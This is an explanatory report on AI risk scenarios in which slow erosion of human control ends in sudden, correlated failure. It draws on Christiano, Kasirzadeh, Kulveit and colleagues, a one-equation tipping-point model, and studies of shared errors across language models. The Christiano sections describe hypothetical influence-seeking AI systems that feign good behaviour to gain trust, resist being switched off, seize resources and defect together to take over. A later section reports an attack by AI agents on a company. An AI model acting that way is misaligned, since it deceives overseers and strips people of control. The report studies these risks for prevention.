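# Slow erosion that ends in sudden, correlated failure of AI systems

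## The scenario and where it comes from

Several researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a catastrophe in two stages. Over years, companies, governments and armies hand more and more of their work to AI systems. People gradually lose control over what those systems do, along with the skills and spare capacity they would need to manage without them. This slow loss is the *erosion*. Much of this is visible as it happens. Then comes a short final shift, the *abrupt ending*, in which many of the systems turn against people at the same time, or an economy that depends on them fails all at once, faster than anyone can respond.

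In this report, an AI system is a computer program, or several working together, that does work people would otherwise do using their own judgement. Developers build most such systems by machine learning, in which they choose a measure of success and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the program until it scores well. Because the developers don't write the program's rules by hand, they may not know what it is aiming at. *Alignment*, in the narrow sense, means that a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, and applies it to economies and states as well as to software. An economy could drift away from what people want even if every program in it faithfully followed its instructions.

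Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* explains that extinction would qualify, but so could a future in which people survive indefinitely with no say over where their civilisation goes. It adds that a collapse of civilisation must be global to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never regain its full potential, and classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, as catastrophic.

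Philosophers still dispute how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, meaning a fall in how good the future is likely to be. In a slow scenario, the choice affects when the catastrophe occurs, because expected value can fall during the erosion, years before anything visibly breaks.

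### From slow loss of steering to sudden breakdown

The main source for the two-stage story is *What failure looks like*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. Christiano wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His story assumes that AI improves over several years and spreads widely through society, and he wrote that much faster progress would move his expectations back towards the stock image. The story also assumes that people fail to solve alignment in the narrow sense, though in the comments Christiano said his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

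Part I of the story is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work this way for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it favors the measurable goal in each pair.

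Christiano then describes how the measures stop tracking their purposes. A police force reduces complaints and raises the public's sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. Companies keep raising profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to do some good with their money end up surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into believing they have.

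For a while people spot these problems and patch them. As the world grows more complicated, the patching becomes too hard for people to reason through unaided, so they automate it too, and the automated repair also aims at an easily measured target. A state that slows this automation falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, and well-informed observers can disagree in good faith about whether any of this is worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and in his scenario human values end up as one weak force among many in a civilisation spreading through the stars.

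Read alone, Part I looks like a forecast of a lasting partial loss of control, with humans alive but irrelevant, and an article in Vox read it that way. In the comments, Christiano conceded that Part I is misleading on this point, especially its last sentence. He expected robots to take over soon after, perhaps within about a year, so the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker. He had focused on this period because he thought it held the last chances to prevent the outcome. Part I therefore gives little support to the idea that a partial loss of control would last.

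Part II introduces the *influence-seeking system*, which behaves well while good behavior gains it influence but would stop if something else gained it more. Influence here includes command of armies as well as persuasion. Training tries vast numbers of candidate programs and keeps those that score well. Once the candidates understand the world well enough, an influence-seeking one will score well too, because people trust and use programs that perform well. Developers cannot use the score alone to distinguish it from a program that simply pursues the intended goal.

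Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a capable program to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes programs little by little, and a program might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Removing it could be hard because, if people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain responsibility, and because any automated overseer comes out of the same kind of training.

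At first these systems make themselves useful, but occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being switched off. Such a failure could serve as a *warning shot*, a survivable harm that shows people a larger danger. Christiano argued that because mitigation is expensive, people may not act without a clear warning, but if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would provide that warning.

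The erosion ends when society could no longer recover from a *correlated* automation failure, in which many systems fail at the same time more often than they would if their failures were independent. Past that point, Christiano argued, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. He called the result a "rapid phase transition", a term from physics for changes such as water turning to ice. He expected it to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible at such a time and there would be local shocks to trigger the failures. One such shock causes a few systems to go wrong. Their failure enlarges the disturbance, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and those systems fail too, while frightened people also make mistakes.

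From the outside, this might look like any other breakdown of a complicated, brittle society. For Christiano, the difference is that it leaves behind a population of capable influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of. He also sketched a version with no visible destruction, in which military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out. When they try to respond, they rely on the same automated institutions and fail for the same reason.

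Christiano noted at the start of the post that the two parts interact. Part II begins in the world that Part I describes, and he saw no clean line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure. A police system that hides its failures could be an example of either. The slow part also matters to the sudden one because a society that can no longer check its automated institutions would struggle to notice influence-seeking, and struggle even more to run things by hand when the systems stop following instructions. The post offers a mechanism whose steps others can examine one at a time, but no estimate, model or data. Christiano himself wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

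### Whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment

Ord's book defines a catastrophe more strictly, as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. He says that a true existential catastrophe must be the point where humanity failed. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this passage as typical of a way of thinking she wants to change. She thinks writers on AI have mostly imagined abrupt events caused by a superintelligence, and have treated manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure software separately, as social or ethical risks.

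She compares two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that existential risk from superintelligent AI is the risk of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here means the capacity to absorb a shock and return to normal.

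In the decisive case, a single AI system with access to nearly everything causes the trouble, and each gain in its power makes the next gain easier. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each disturb some part of society. These disturbances spread along particular links between the economy, politics and the military, strengthen one another where they meet, and each time leave society less able to correct itself. Society can recover locally along the way while becoming more fragile overall. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040, in which a cyberattack on power grids is the trigger.

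The contrast with Ord is narrower than it first appears. His wording requires a decisive event but doesn't limit how long the lead-up takes, and the accumulative hypothesis ends with such an event. Kasirzadeh points out that Ord describes climate change as a gradual and continuous process. She adds that nobody had made the corresponding point about existential risk from AI, but Christiano's 2019 post had described a slow AI catastrophe. Her hypothesis differs from the older picture in its account of the years before the collapse, and in allowing ordinary AI systems to do the damage without superintelligence.

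Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it, and her accumulative hypothesis requires a collapse from which the world could not recover. She leaves the value of the critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper and calls for simulations to test the idea. The hypothesis therefore remains a claim about what could happen, without an estimate of how likely it is.

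Kulveit and colleagues go further and leave out the triggering event. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. Labor has received around 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms then compete for that money. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and for soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems come to do most of the work, this dependence weakens, even if every AI system follows its instructions and none is plotting anything.

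Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human oversight loses to one that does not, and the same holds between states. Obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the revenue, people keep their income but depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism believable for governments, but it is weaker evidence for their claim that the change would be permanent, because oil states still need people to staff their ministries and security forces, and no economy has yet run without human labor.

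Their argument, if it holds, shows that humanity could lose control for good without any abrupt ending, but not that an abrupt ending is unlikely along the way. People who had lost their economic and political influence, and who relied on machinery they could not operate, would be very vulnerable if it suddenly failed.

### Onset, ending and severity

Much of the disagreement among these accounts comes from not separating how fast the trouble builds, how fast the final collapse happens, and how bad the final state is. Kasirzadeh, for example, compares accumulative risk to the proliferation of nuclear weapons, since each new weapon adds a little to the danger. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction but uses nuclear war as an example of decisive risk. Both are right, because a war fought with arsenals that took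 decades to build could be over in a day.

Vredenburgh uses banking as an example of a danger that builds slowly and ends suddenly. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system withstood shocks and few people saw a reason for stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that the system could no longer withstand them. No single bank set out to cause the crisis. The world economy was damaged and then recovered, which suggests that a slow build-up and sudden failure can be survivable, although it ends in permanent loss in the scenarios Christiano and Kasirzadeh describe.

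A gradual process can still have a severe result. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people are no longer useful to the economy and struggle to obtain food, land and energy. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, even if every step towards it is slow.

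The paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2003, is the standard example of a catastrophe that is sudden from start to finish. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system removes the humans who might switch it off and turns everything it can reach, including their bodies, into paperclips. It is powerful enough to do this even if society hasn't already been weakened.

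| Case | Build-up | Ending | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part II | Slow | Sudden | Humans lose control completely |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative hypothesis | Slow | Sudden, after a trigger | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Banking crisis | Slow | Sudden | Serious damage, then recovery |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Slow | Slow | From lost influence amid wealth to extinction |
| Paperclip maximizer | Sudden | Sudden | Extinction |

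The last column allows for an *intermediate outcome*, a lasting state in which people have lost much of their control or their prospects but not nearly all. Whether such a state could last is a separate question from how people reach it. In a 2019 reply to Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that it could last.

The abrupt ending can take two forms, which Christiano's story merges. In *joint defection*, many influence-seeking systems stop cooperating with people at about the same time because cooperation no longer serves them. In economy-wide failure, faults spread through an automated economy too quickly to contain because its parts depend on each other so directly. Economy-wide failure doesn't require any machine to have hidden aims, and neither does Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. It would also leave people with a different task, because broken machinery doesn't resist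 repair as defected systems might, though it may still be impossible to fix.

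## How slow change can end in a sudden shift, and whether it gives warning

Kasirzadeh draws on the study of complex systems to explain why years of gradual change might end in a sudden jump. At critical thresholds, she writes, a small disturbance can rapidly change how a whole system behaves, much as glass shatters under rising pressure. She mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of such jumps, but considers it too technical to apply in detail in her paper. One equation is enough to show the basic idea, and it also suggests a way to see the jump coming.

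### A threshold in one equation

Let x measure how badly a society is working. A value near −1 means that it functions, and a value near +1 means that it has collapsed. Let a be a stress that rises slowly, such as growing dependence on AI systems that people can neither check nor replace. Suppose that x changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = a + x − x³

The middle term is a feedback that pushes x further from zero, so a society that is coping tends to keep coping, and one that is breaking down tends to break down further. The last term stops x from growing without limit. With no stress (a = 0), x can rest at −1, 0 or +1. The states at −1 and +1 are stable because x returns to them after a small push. At 0, even the slightest push sends x towards −1 or +1, so 0 is the boundary between functioning and collapse.

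Under stress, the resting states are the values of x for which a = x³ − x. As a rises from 0 to 0.3, the functioning state moves only from −1 to about −0.79, while the boundary moves towards it. The two meet at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, when a reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that level of stress the functioning state no longer exists, and x climbs to the collapsed state at about 1.15. So x moves by 0.42 over the whole approach to the threshold, then by 1.73 with almost no further rise in stress. If a rises slowly enough, the jump takes only a small part of the total time. Mathematicians call this kind of threshold a *fold* or *saddle-node bifurcation*.

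Reducing the stress a little doesn't undo the jump. The society functioned at a = 0.3 before the collapse, but returning a to 0.3 afterwards only lowers x to about 1.13, and removing the stress altogether leaves x at 1. The collapsed state disappears only when a falls to about −0.385, and x then drops back to the functioning side. The need to go back well past the point where a shift happened in order to undo it is called *hysteresis*. Here the stress has to fall by twice as much as it rose. If a stood for dependence on AI, returning to the old level of dependence would not be enough, and a negative value might mean a deliberate effort to rebuild what people had lost.

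Nobody has shown that society's dependence on AI follows this equation or one like it. There is no measure of x or a, and a single number could hardly describe a society. The jump also depends on the choice of equation. If the rule were dx/dt = a − x, harm would rise in proportion to stress and fall again when the stress fell. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes a case between these two, in which a system changes steeply over a narrow range of conditions but has no fold.

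We can't tell from the equation whether a partial loss of control could last. It has no stable state between about −0.58 and 0.58, but only because a cubic equation of this form can have at most two stable states. An equation with higher powers of x could have a third between them. The model shows that slow stress can produce a sudden collapse that is hard to reverse, without any sudden cause, but not whether AI creates such a situation.

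### Slowing down before the jump

Before the threshold, x changes little, but the speed at which it recovers from small shocks falls much more. This is called *critical slowing down*. Close to the functioning state, a small displacement shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which is 2 when there is no stress, about 0.86 at a = 0.3, and 0 at the threshold, where x no longer recovers at all.

| Stress a | Functioning state x | Recovery rate | Sudden push in x needed to cause collapse | Correlation between successive readings |
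|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.385 (threshold) | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matters because outsiders can rarely give a society a small push and time its recovery, but they can observe how it fluctuates under the shocks that arrive anyway. Suppose a random shock arrives once in each unit of time. If the recovery rate is high, x has mostly recovered from one shock when the next comes. If the rate is low, the effects overlap, so each reading resembles the one before. Statisticians call this resemblance *autocorrelation*. The fluctuations also get larger. By Scheffer and colleagues' formula, the variance of the readings is about 1.02 times that of a single shock at a = 0 and about 3.2 times at a = 0.38.

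They concluded that slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance could serve as early-warning signals in many kinds of system, because systems near a fold behave alike even if they are otherwise unrelated. In models, recovery usually starts to slow far from the threshold. They also described *flickering*, in which shocks briefly knock a system into the other state and back before it shifts for good. They cautioned that a trend in these signals might show that a shift was becoming more likely, but its timing would remain hard to predict.

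Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons had already confirmed that recovery slows near such points. Outside the laboratory, one analysis found rising autocorrelation before each of eight ancient abrupt climate changes, including the one that covered Antarctica in ice about 34 million years ago. The variance of the brain's electrical signal can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. Fishing makes fish populations fluctuate more. Results from financial markets, the example closest to an automated economy, were mixed, since some upheavals follow rising volatility and others follow unusual calm. Traders also destroy any reliable signal by exploiting it for profit.

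Later experiments strengthened the case in living systems. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several of them. Yeast populations recovered more slowly when experimenters reduced them to near the density at which they would die out. Cyanobacteria also recovered more slowly as they approached a threshold that depends on light. In a much larger experiment, researchers added a predator to a lake to push its food web towards a sudden change, and kept a neighboring lake as a control. They detected warning signals as the food web approached the change.

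The fullest count of studies that apply early-warning signals to real data is *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), which covers 229 papers. The signals worked in 67.8% of them, clearly failed in only 3.4%, and gave mixed or inconclusive results in the rest. Dakos and colleagues advise caution about this success rate because many of the studies used simple systems or laboratory conditions, most looked for signals after researchers knew that a shift had occurred, and journals are less likely to publish failures. None of the clear failures came from the social sciences, probably more because failures there go unpublished than because societies are predictable.

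### How the signals can mislead

An abrupt shift, a threshold and critical slowing down can each occur without the other two. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain in which a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, with no change beforehand in the variance of the populations. In another model, the variance of a prey population fell as the population approached collapse. Critical slowing down can also precede a smooth change with no threshold. An observer who doesn't know how a system works therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in variance whether an abrupt shift is coming.

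Sudden shifts can also be harder to anticipate in systems with many connected parts. In some models of dry grassland, each patch of ground has its own threshold but also affects its neighbors. Once the climate is dry enough, a collapse in one place can spread across the whole area even though no patch was near its own threshold, and slowing down does not warn of it. A failure that spreads through an automated economy might be similar. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) considers chains in which one part's collapse tips the next. The later part may give warning only while the earlier one is already collapsing, not during the slow build-up.

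Observers can also miss the warning signals by measuring the wrong variable. In a model with young fish, adult fish and predators, the signals appeared only in the number of young fish, and only when the random shocks affected the young. If AI were eroding society's resilience, output or employment could stay steady while the loss showed clearly in something nobody was recording.

A large shock can push a system out of its functioning state well before it reaches the threshold. In the equation above, a sudden push of 0.5 does no lasting harm at a = 0, because the boundary is at a distance of 1. At a = 0.3, the same push crosses the boundary and causes collapse, although the threshold is still some way off. Christiano expected the final failure to begin during such a shock, which might be a war, a disaster or a cyberattack. Measuring recovery rates would not predict when the shock was coming,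 but it might show that society had become less able to survive one. Dakos and colleagues think that early-warning signals can detect this kind of growing vulnerability.

Dakos and colleagues also describe *rate-induced tipping*, in which conditions change too fast for a system to keep up, even though it would have survived the same change made slowly. The usual warning signals depend on stress building slowly compared with the time a system takes to recover, which may not be the case for AI.

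*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) points out that researchers who search long historical records for collapses will find some that happened by chance, even though each of these was very unlikely in advance. The title comes from a similar problem in a 1968 California court case. A mathematician had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, and a lower court convicted a man who matched. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

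Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They held conditions constant, so no gradual change was pushing the populations towards a threshold, but some still collapsed by chance. In 266 of these cases, they examined the period before the collapse. Many showed the rising variance and autocorrelation that are supposed to warn of an approaching threshold. A chance collapse requires a quick run of losses, during which each reading is close to the last one and far from the long-term average. This raises both statistics.

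Boettiger and Hastings argue that these were not successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast each population was still more likely to recover than to die out. A stricter method, which fitted a model of an approaching fold to the data, found no sign of one in any of the 266. Experiments with many copies of a system also avoid the problem, because the researchers see the copies that survive. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two researchers, reported that common signals can have severe error rates even under favorable assumptions.

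This counts against using past financial crashes or fallen states to show that societies give warning, if people chose those cases because they ended badly. It counts even more against forecasts about AI, because there is no second world economy to compare ours with.

### Measurements of dependence on AI

Nobody appears to have measured critical slowing down in people's dependence on AI. The nearest work is *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which models human capability and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. In the model, people improve by doing the tasks they keep and forget how to do the ones they hand over. They delegate more when AI is better than they are, and when others delegate. K is the capability of AI, where 1 is the level of a fully capable person.

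In simulations of 100 people, average human capability stayed above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85. Their equations imply a kind of critical slowing down. When people do everything themselves, a small rise in delegation dies away at a rate proportional to 1 − K. As AI approaches the human level, people would therefore take longer to return to their old habits after trying it. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for warning signals but report no such measurements.

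They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which follows from the form of the equations. They estimated those rates from studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS, with one measured decline in each. One measurement can't distinguish a steady loss from the start of a collapse. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. Those data end before chatbots came into wide use.

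Park and colleagues estimate from test scores that GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023 and that later models are well above it, although they warn that such tests may exaggerate what AI can do in practice. If their model is right, skills should already be heading for collapse wherever people rely heavily on these systems. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that early studies have not established a lasting decline once the assistance stops, and that the effects over decades remain unknown. So the threshold is unsupported, but the studies so far are too short to rule it out.

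Even the amount of dependence is hard to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for new ways to measure how people rely on language models over the course of a conversation. Critical slowing down is even harder to detect, because detecting it requires measuring the same quantity repeatedly over a long period.

One direct test would be to switch off an AI service briefly, at regular intervals and in the same workplaces, and record how long people take to return to their usual output. If recovery from identical outages took longer each year, that would be good evidence of shrinking resilience. It wouldn't prove that a threshold lay ahead, since smooth changes can slow recovery too. New models could also make the results hard to interpret. Park and colleagues' estimate of K was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, which looks more like a step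 than a slow rise.

Such a test would suit economy-wide failure better than joint defection, because an influence-seeking system's behavior need not become slower or more erratic before it defects.

### Whether preventing small failures removes the warning

People might instead learn of the danger from a medium-sized failure that does real harm. Christiano feared that they might never see one because they would be too good at stopping small failures. His argument in *What failure looks like* assumes that people will understand in general terms how automated systems could fail together but won't know how large the risk is, so small failures alone won't persuade them to pay for protection. It also assumes that stopping small failures does little to prevent the largest one.

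The last premise most needs defence. If catching small failures made large ones less likely to the same degree, people could do without the warning. Christiano's point that tests favor whatever seems nice is a reason to doubt that catching small failures helps this much with influence-seeking systems. For ordinary faults, there would have to be a different reason. Perhaps a long run without serious trouble persuades people to depend on automation even more, so that a rare fault does more damage. This is plausible, but Christiano gives no evidence for it.

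Suppose in the equation that engineers halve the size of the everyday shocks while a rises from 0 to 0.3. Smaller shocks are less likely to push the society over the boundary early, but the threshold is still at 0.385. The variance of the readings falls by about 70%, so society looks calmer even though its margin of safety has shrunk. The correlation between successive readings still rises, from 0.14 to 0.42, so a careful observer could notice the change. Scheffer and colleagues warn more generally that a change in the pattern of disturbances can distort or cancel the signals.

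However, small failures can teach people how to prevent large ones. Suppose one of Christiano's automated corporations tries to run off with its investors' money and the bank stops the transfer. If investigators work out why training produced such a system, and developers then change how they train all similar systems, they have reduced the larger danger without anyone losing money. The lack of medium-sized failures would then be a sign of success. Christiano's worry would still apply if the bank only blocked that one transfer.

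Small failures may also keep people in practice, because each outage forces them to do the work themselves. In Park and colleagues' simulations with K at 0.9, average human capability settled at 0.127 when AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. This follows largely from the model's assumption that people learn by doing, and losing AI for a quarter of the time is not a small failure. The result also supports Christiano in part, because people benefit only from outages they experience. Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI would leave people most vulnerable in the long run. Their simulations also suggest that regular practice without AI can preserve skills without anyone having to suffer a failure.

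Both sides of this argument expect few medium-sized failures, so a lack of them doesn't favor either side. What happens after small failures is better evidence. If people are learning from them, the same underlying cause should stop appearing in other systems, and companies and governments should pay for general protection after near misses as well as after real harm. If Christiano is right, the same cause will keep returning in new forms and each repair will be narrow. The attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may count as a warning shot, and the breadth of the response to it is evidence about which side is right.

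Realistic drills would be a better test than waiting for incidents, because they can reveal weak defences without a catastrophe. Each year, an organisation could rehearse losing many automated systems at once and compare the results with its record of small failures. If small failures become rarer and the drills also go better, the defences probably work against large failures as well as small ones, but if the drills go worse, the organisation has the false calm that Christiano described.

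## What makes many AI systems fail at the same time

AI systems can fail together in three ways. In a *common-cause failure*, one shared fault, input or pressure makes many systems fail without any of them affecting another. Suppose a thousand hospitals buy scheduling software from different suppliers, but all of it runs on the same language model, and an update makes that model confuse two date formats. Every hospital books operations on the wrong days, although their systems never exchange data. In a *cascade*, one system's failure makes the next one fail. For example, if a payment system goes down, warehouse software that waits for proof of payment stops releasing goods, and the shops run out. In *joint defection*, the systems work as well as ever but act together against people.

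Christiano's story combines all three. Common cause is the easiest to measure, because researchers can give many AI systems the same questions and compare their mistakes.

### One hundred systems and one shared fault

Suppose a society relies on 100 AI systems, each of which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is small enough to ignore. Now suppose a shared fault stops all of them on 0.1% of days, and on other days each fails independently about 0.9% of the time. Each system still fails on 1% of days, and the average is still one failure a day. But the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is now at least 1 in 1,000, so this would happen about once every three years.

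Nobody could use a record of average reliability to tell these two situations apart, and even a full daily record might not help. There is a 69% chance that the shared fault will not occur in a given year. In such a year, the systems would look slightly more reliable than they are, because each would fail on about 0.9% of days rather than 1%.

The shared fault also makes large failures much more common. If the 100 systems fail independently, ten or more fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. With the shared fault, this happens about once in 1,000 days, and almost always because all 100 have failed. People would therefore be unlikely to see a medium-sized failure that could warn them of a total breakdown.

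More systems would not solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why with a formula for variance, the usual measure of how widely a quantity swings around its average. Let σ² be the variance of a single system's errors, N the number of systems, and ρ the average correlation between pairs of systems, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err alike. The variance of the average error across all the systems is

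Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, because independent errors tend to cancel. The second term doesn't contain N. The variance of the summed errors of N systems has N terms of size σ², one for each system, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides this variance by N². As N grows, the N individual terms become negligible, but the number of pairs grows about as fast as N², so their contribution remains.

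In the example with the shared fault, σ² is 0.0099 and ρ is about 0.10. The share of systems that fail on a given day has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if failures are independent. Raising the number of systems from 100 to 10,000 would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 points if failures are independent, but only to 3.1 with the shared fault.

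By itself, a correlation of 0.10 is a poor guide to how many systems will fail on the worst day. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more systems, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose the shared fault strikes on about 0.4% of days but stops each system with a probability of only one half. The average failure rate is still 1% and the correlation is still about 0.10, but the chance that all 100 systems fail together falls to about 3 × 10⁻³³. When the fault strikes, it typically stops around half of them. The average failure rate and the correlation therefore don't show whether a common cause will lead to partial or total failure.

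### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many current AI systems run on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large collections of writing. An economy that used models from several companies would be safer if those models made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company, and also when both were accurate, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from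 a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

However, if a question has one very plausible wrong answer, two models could both choose it without having anything in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for it in a study of 38 recent models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. The models still shared more errors than this estimate predicted.

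The correction probably goes too far for judging catastrophic risk, because it can remove errors common to every model, which are the most dangerous kind. If all 38 models had picked up the same false belief from similar training data, then when the method compared any two of them, the other 36 would make the shared error look like a tempting answer, and the method would subtract it.

Tieman and Markou also tested whether models that produce text differently fail more independently. They measured similarity by compressing pairs of models' responses together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is the chance level of shared failure and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. This pattern held on all ten sets of questions after allowing for the models' accuracy and the similarity of their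 meaning, but it was statistically clear on only four. Some pairings are therefore much better than others at avoiding shared failures, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would produce.

Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Accurate models agree more simply because both are often right. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions,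 but the researchers did not establish a cause.

This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used the same public leaderboard. Kim and colleagues also found the pattern in two other datasets, including one in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs.

The correlation between models' errors also varies a lot with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored models' errors on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A group of weaker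 models in the same study had an average correlation of 0.90. A low correlation on one kind of work is therefore poor evidence that the same two models would fail independently on another, or in an emergency unlike the tests.

All these studies compare models in pairs, but Chen counted how often every model failed on the same question. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model that used only the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, at least one of the 52 models that had answered them was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model was wrong on 10. The likely explanation is that when many models choose from only a few options, at least one will usually guess right. Multiple-choice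 tests, the most common source of evidence on shared errors, may therefore hide the cases in which every model fails.

Chen's figures rest on few events, and some of the problems that every model missed may just have been very hard or had a mistake in the answer key. The gap between prediction and result also depends on the method, and an earlier version of the analysis, which used the wrong kind of correlation, put it at 32 times rather than about 2.5. Chen proved mathematically that pairwise correlation can understate joint failure, so this weaker claim doesn't depend on the figures.

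### Why organisations choose the same system

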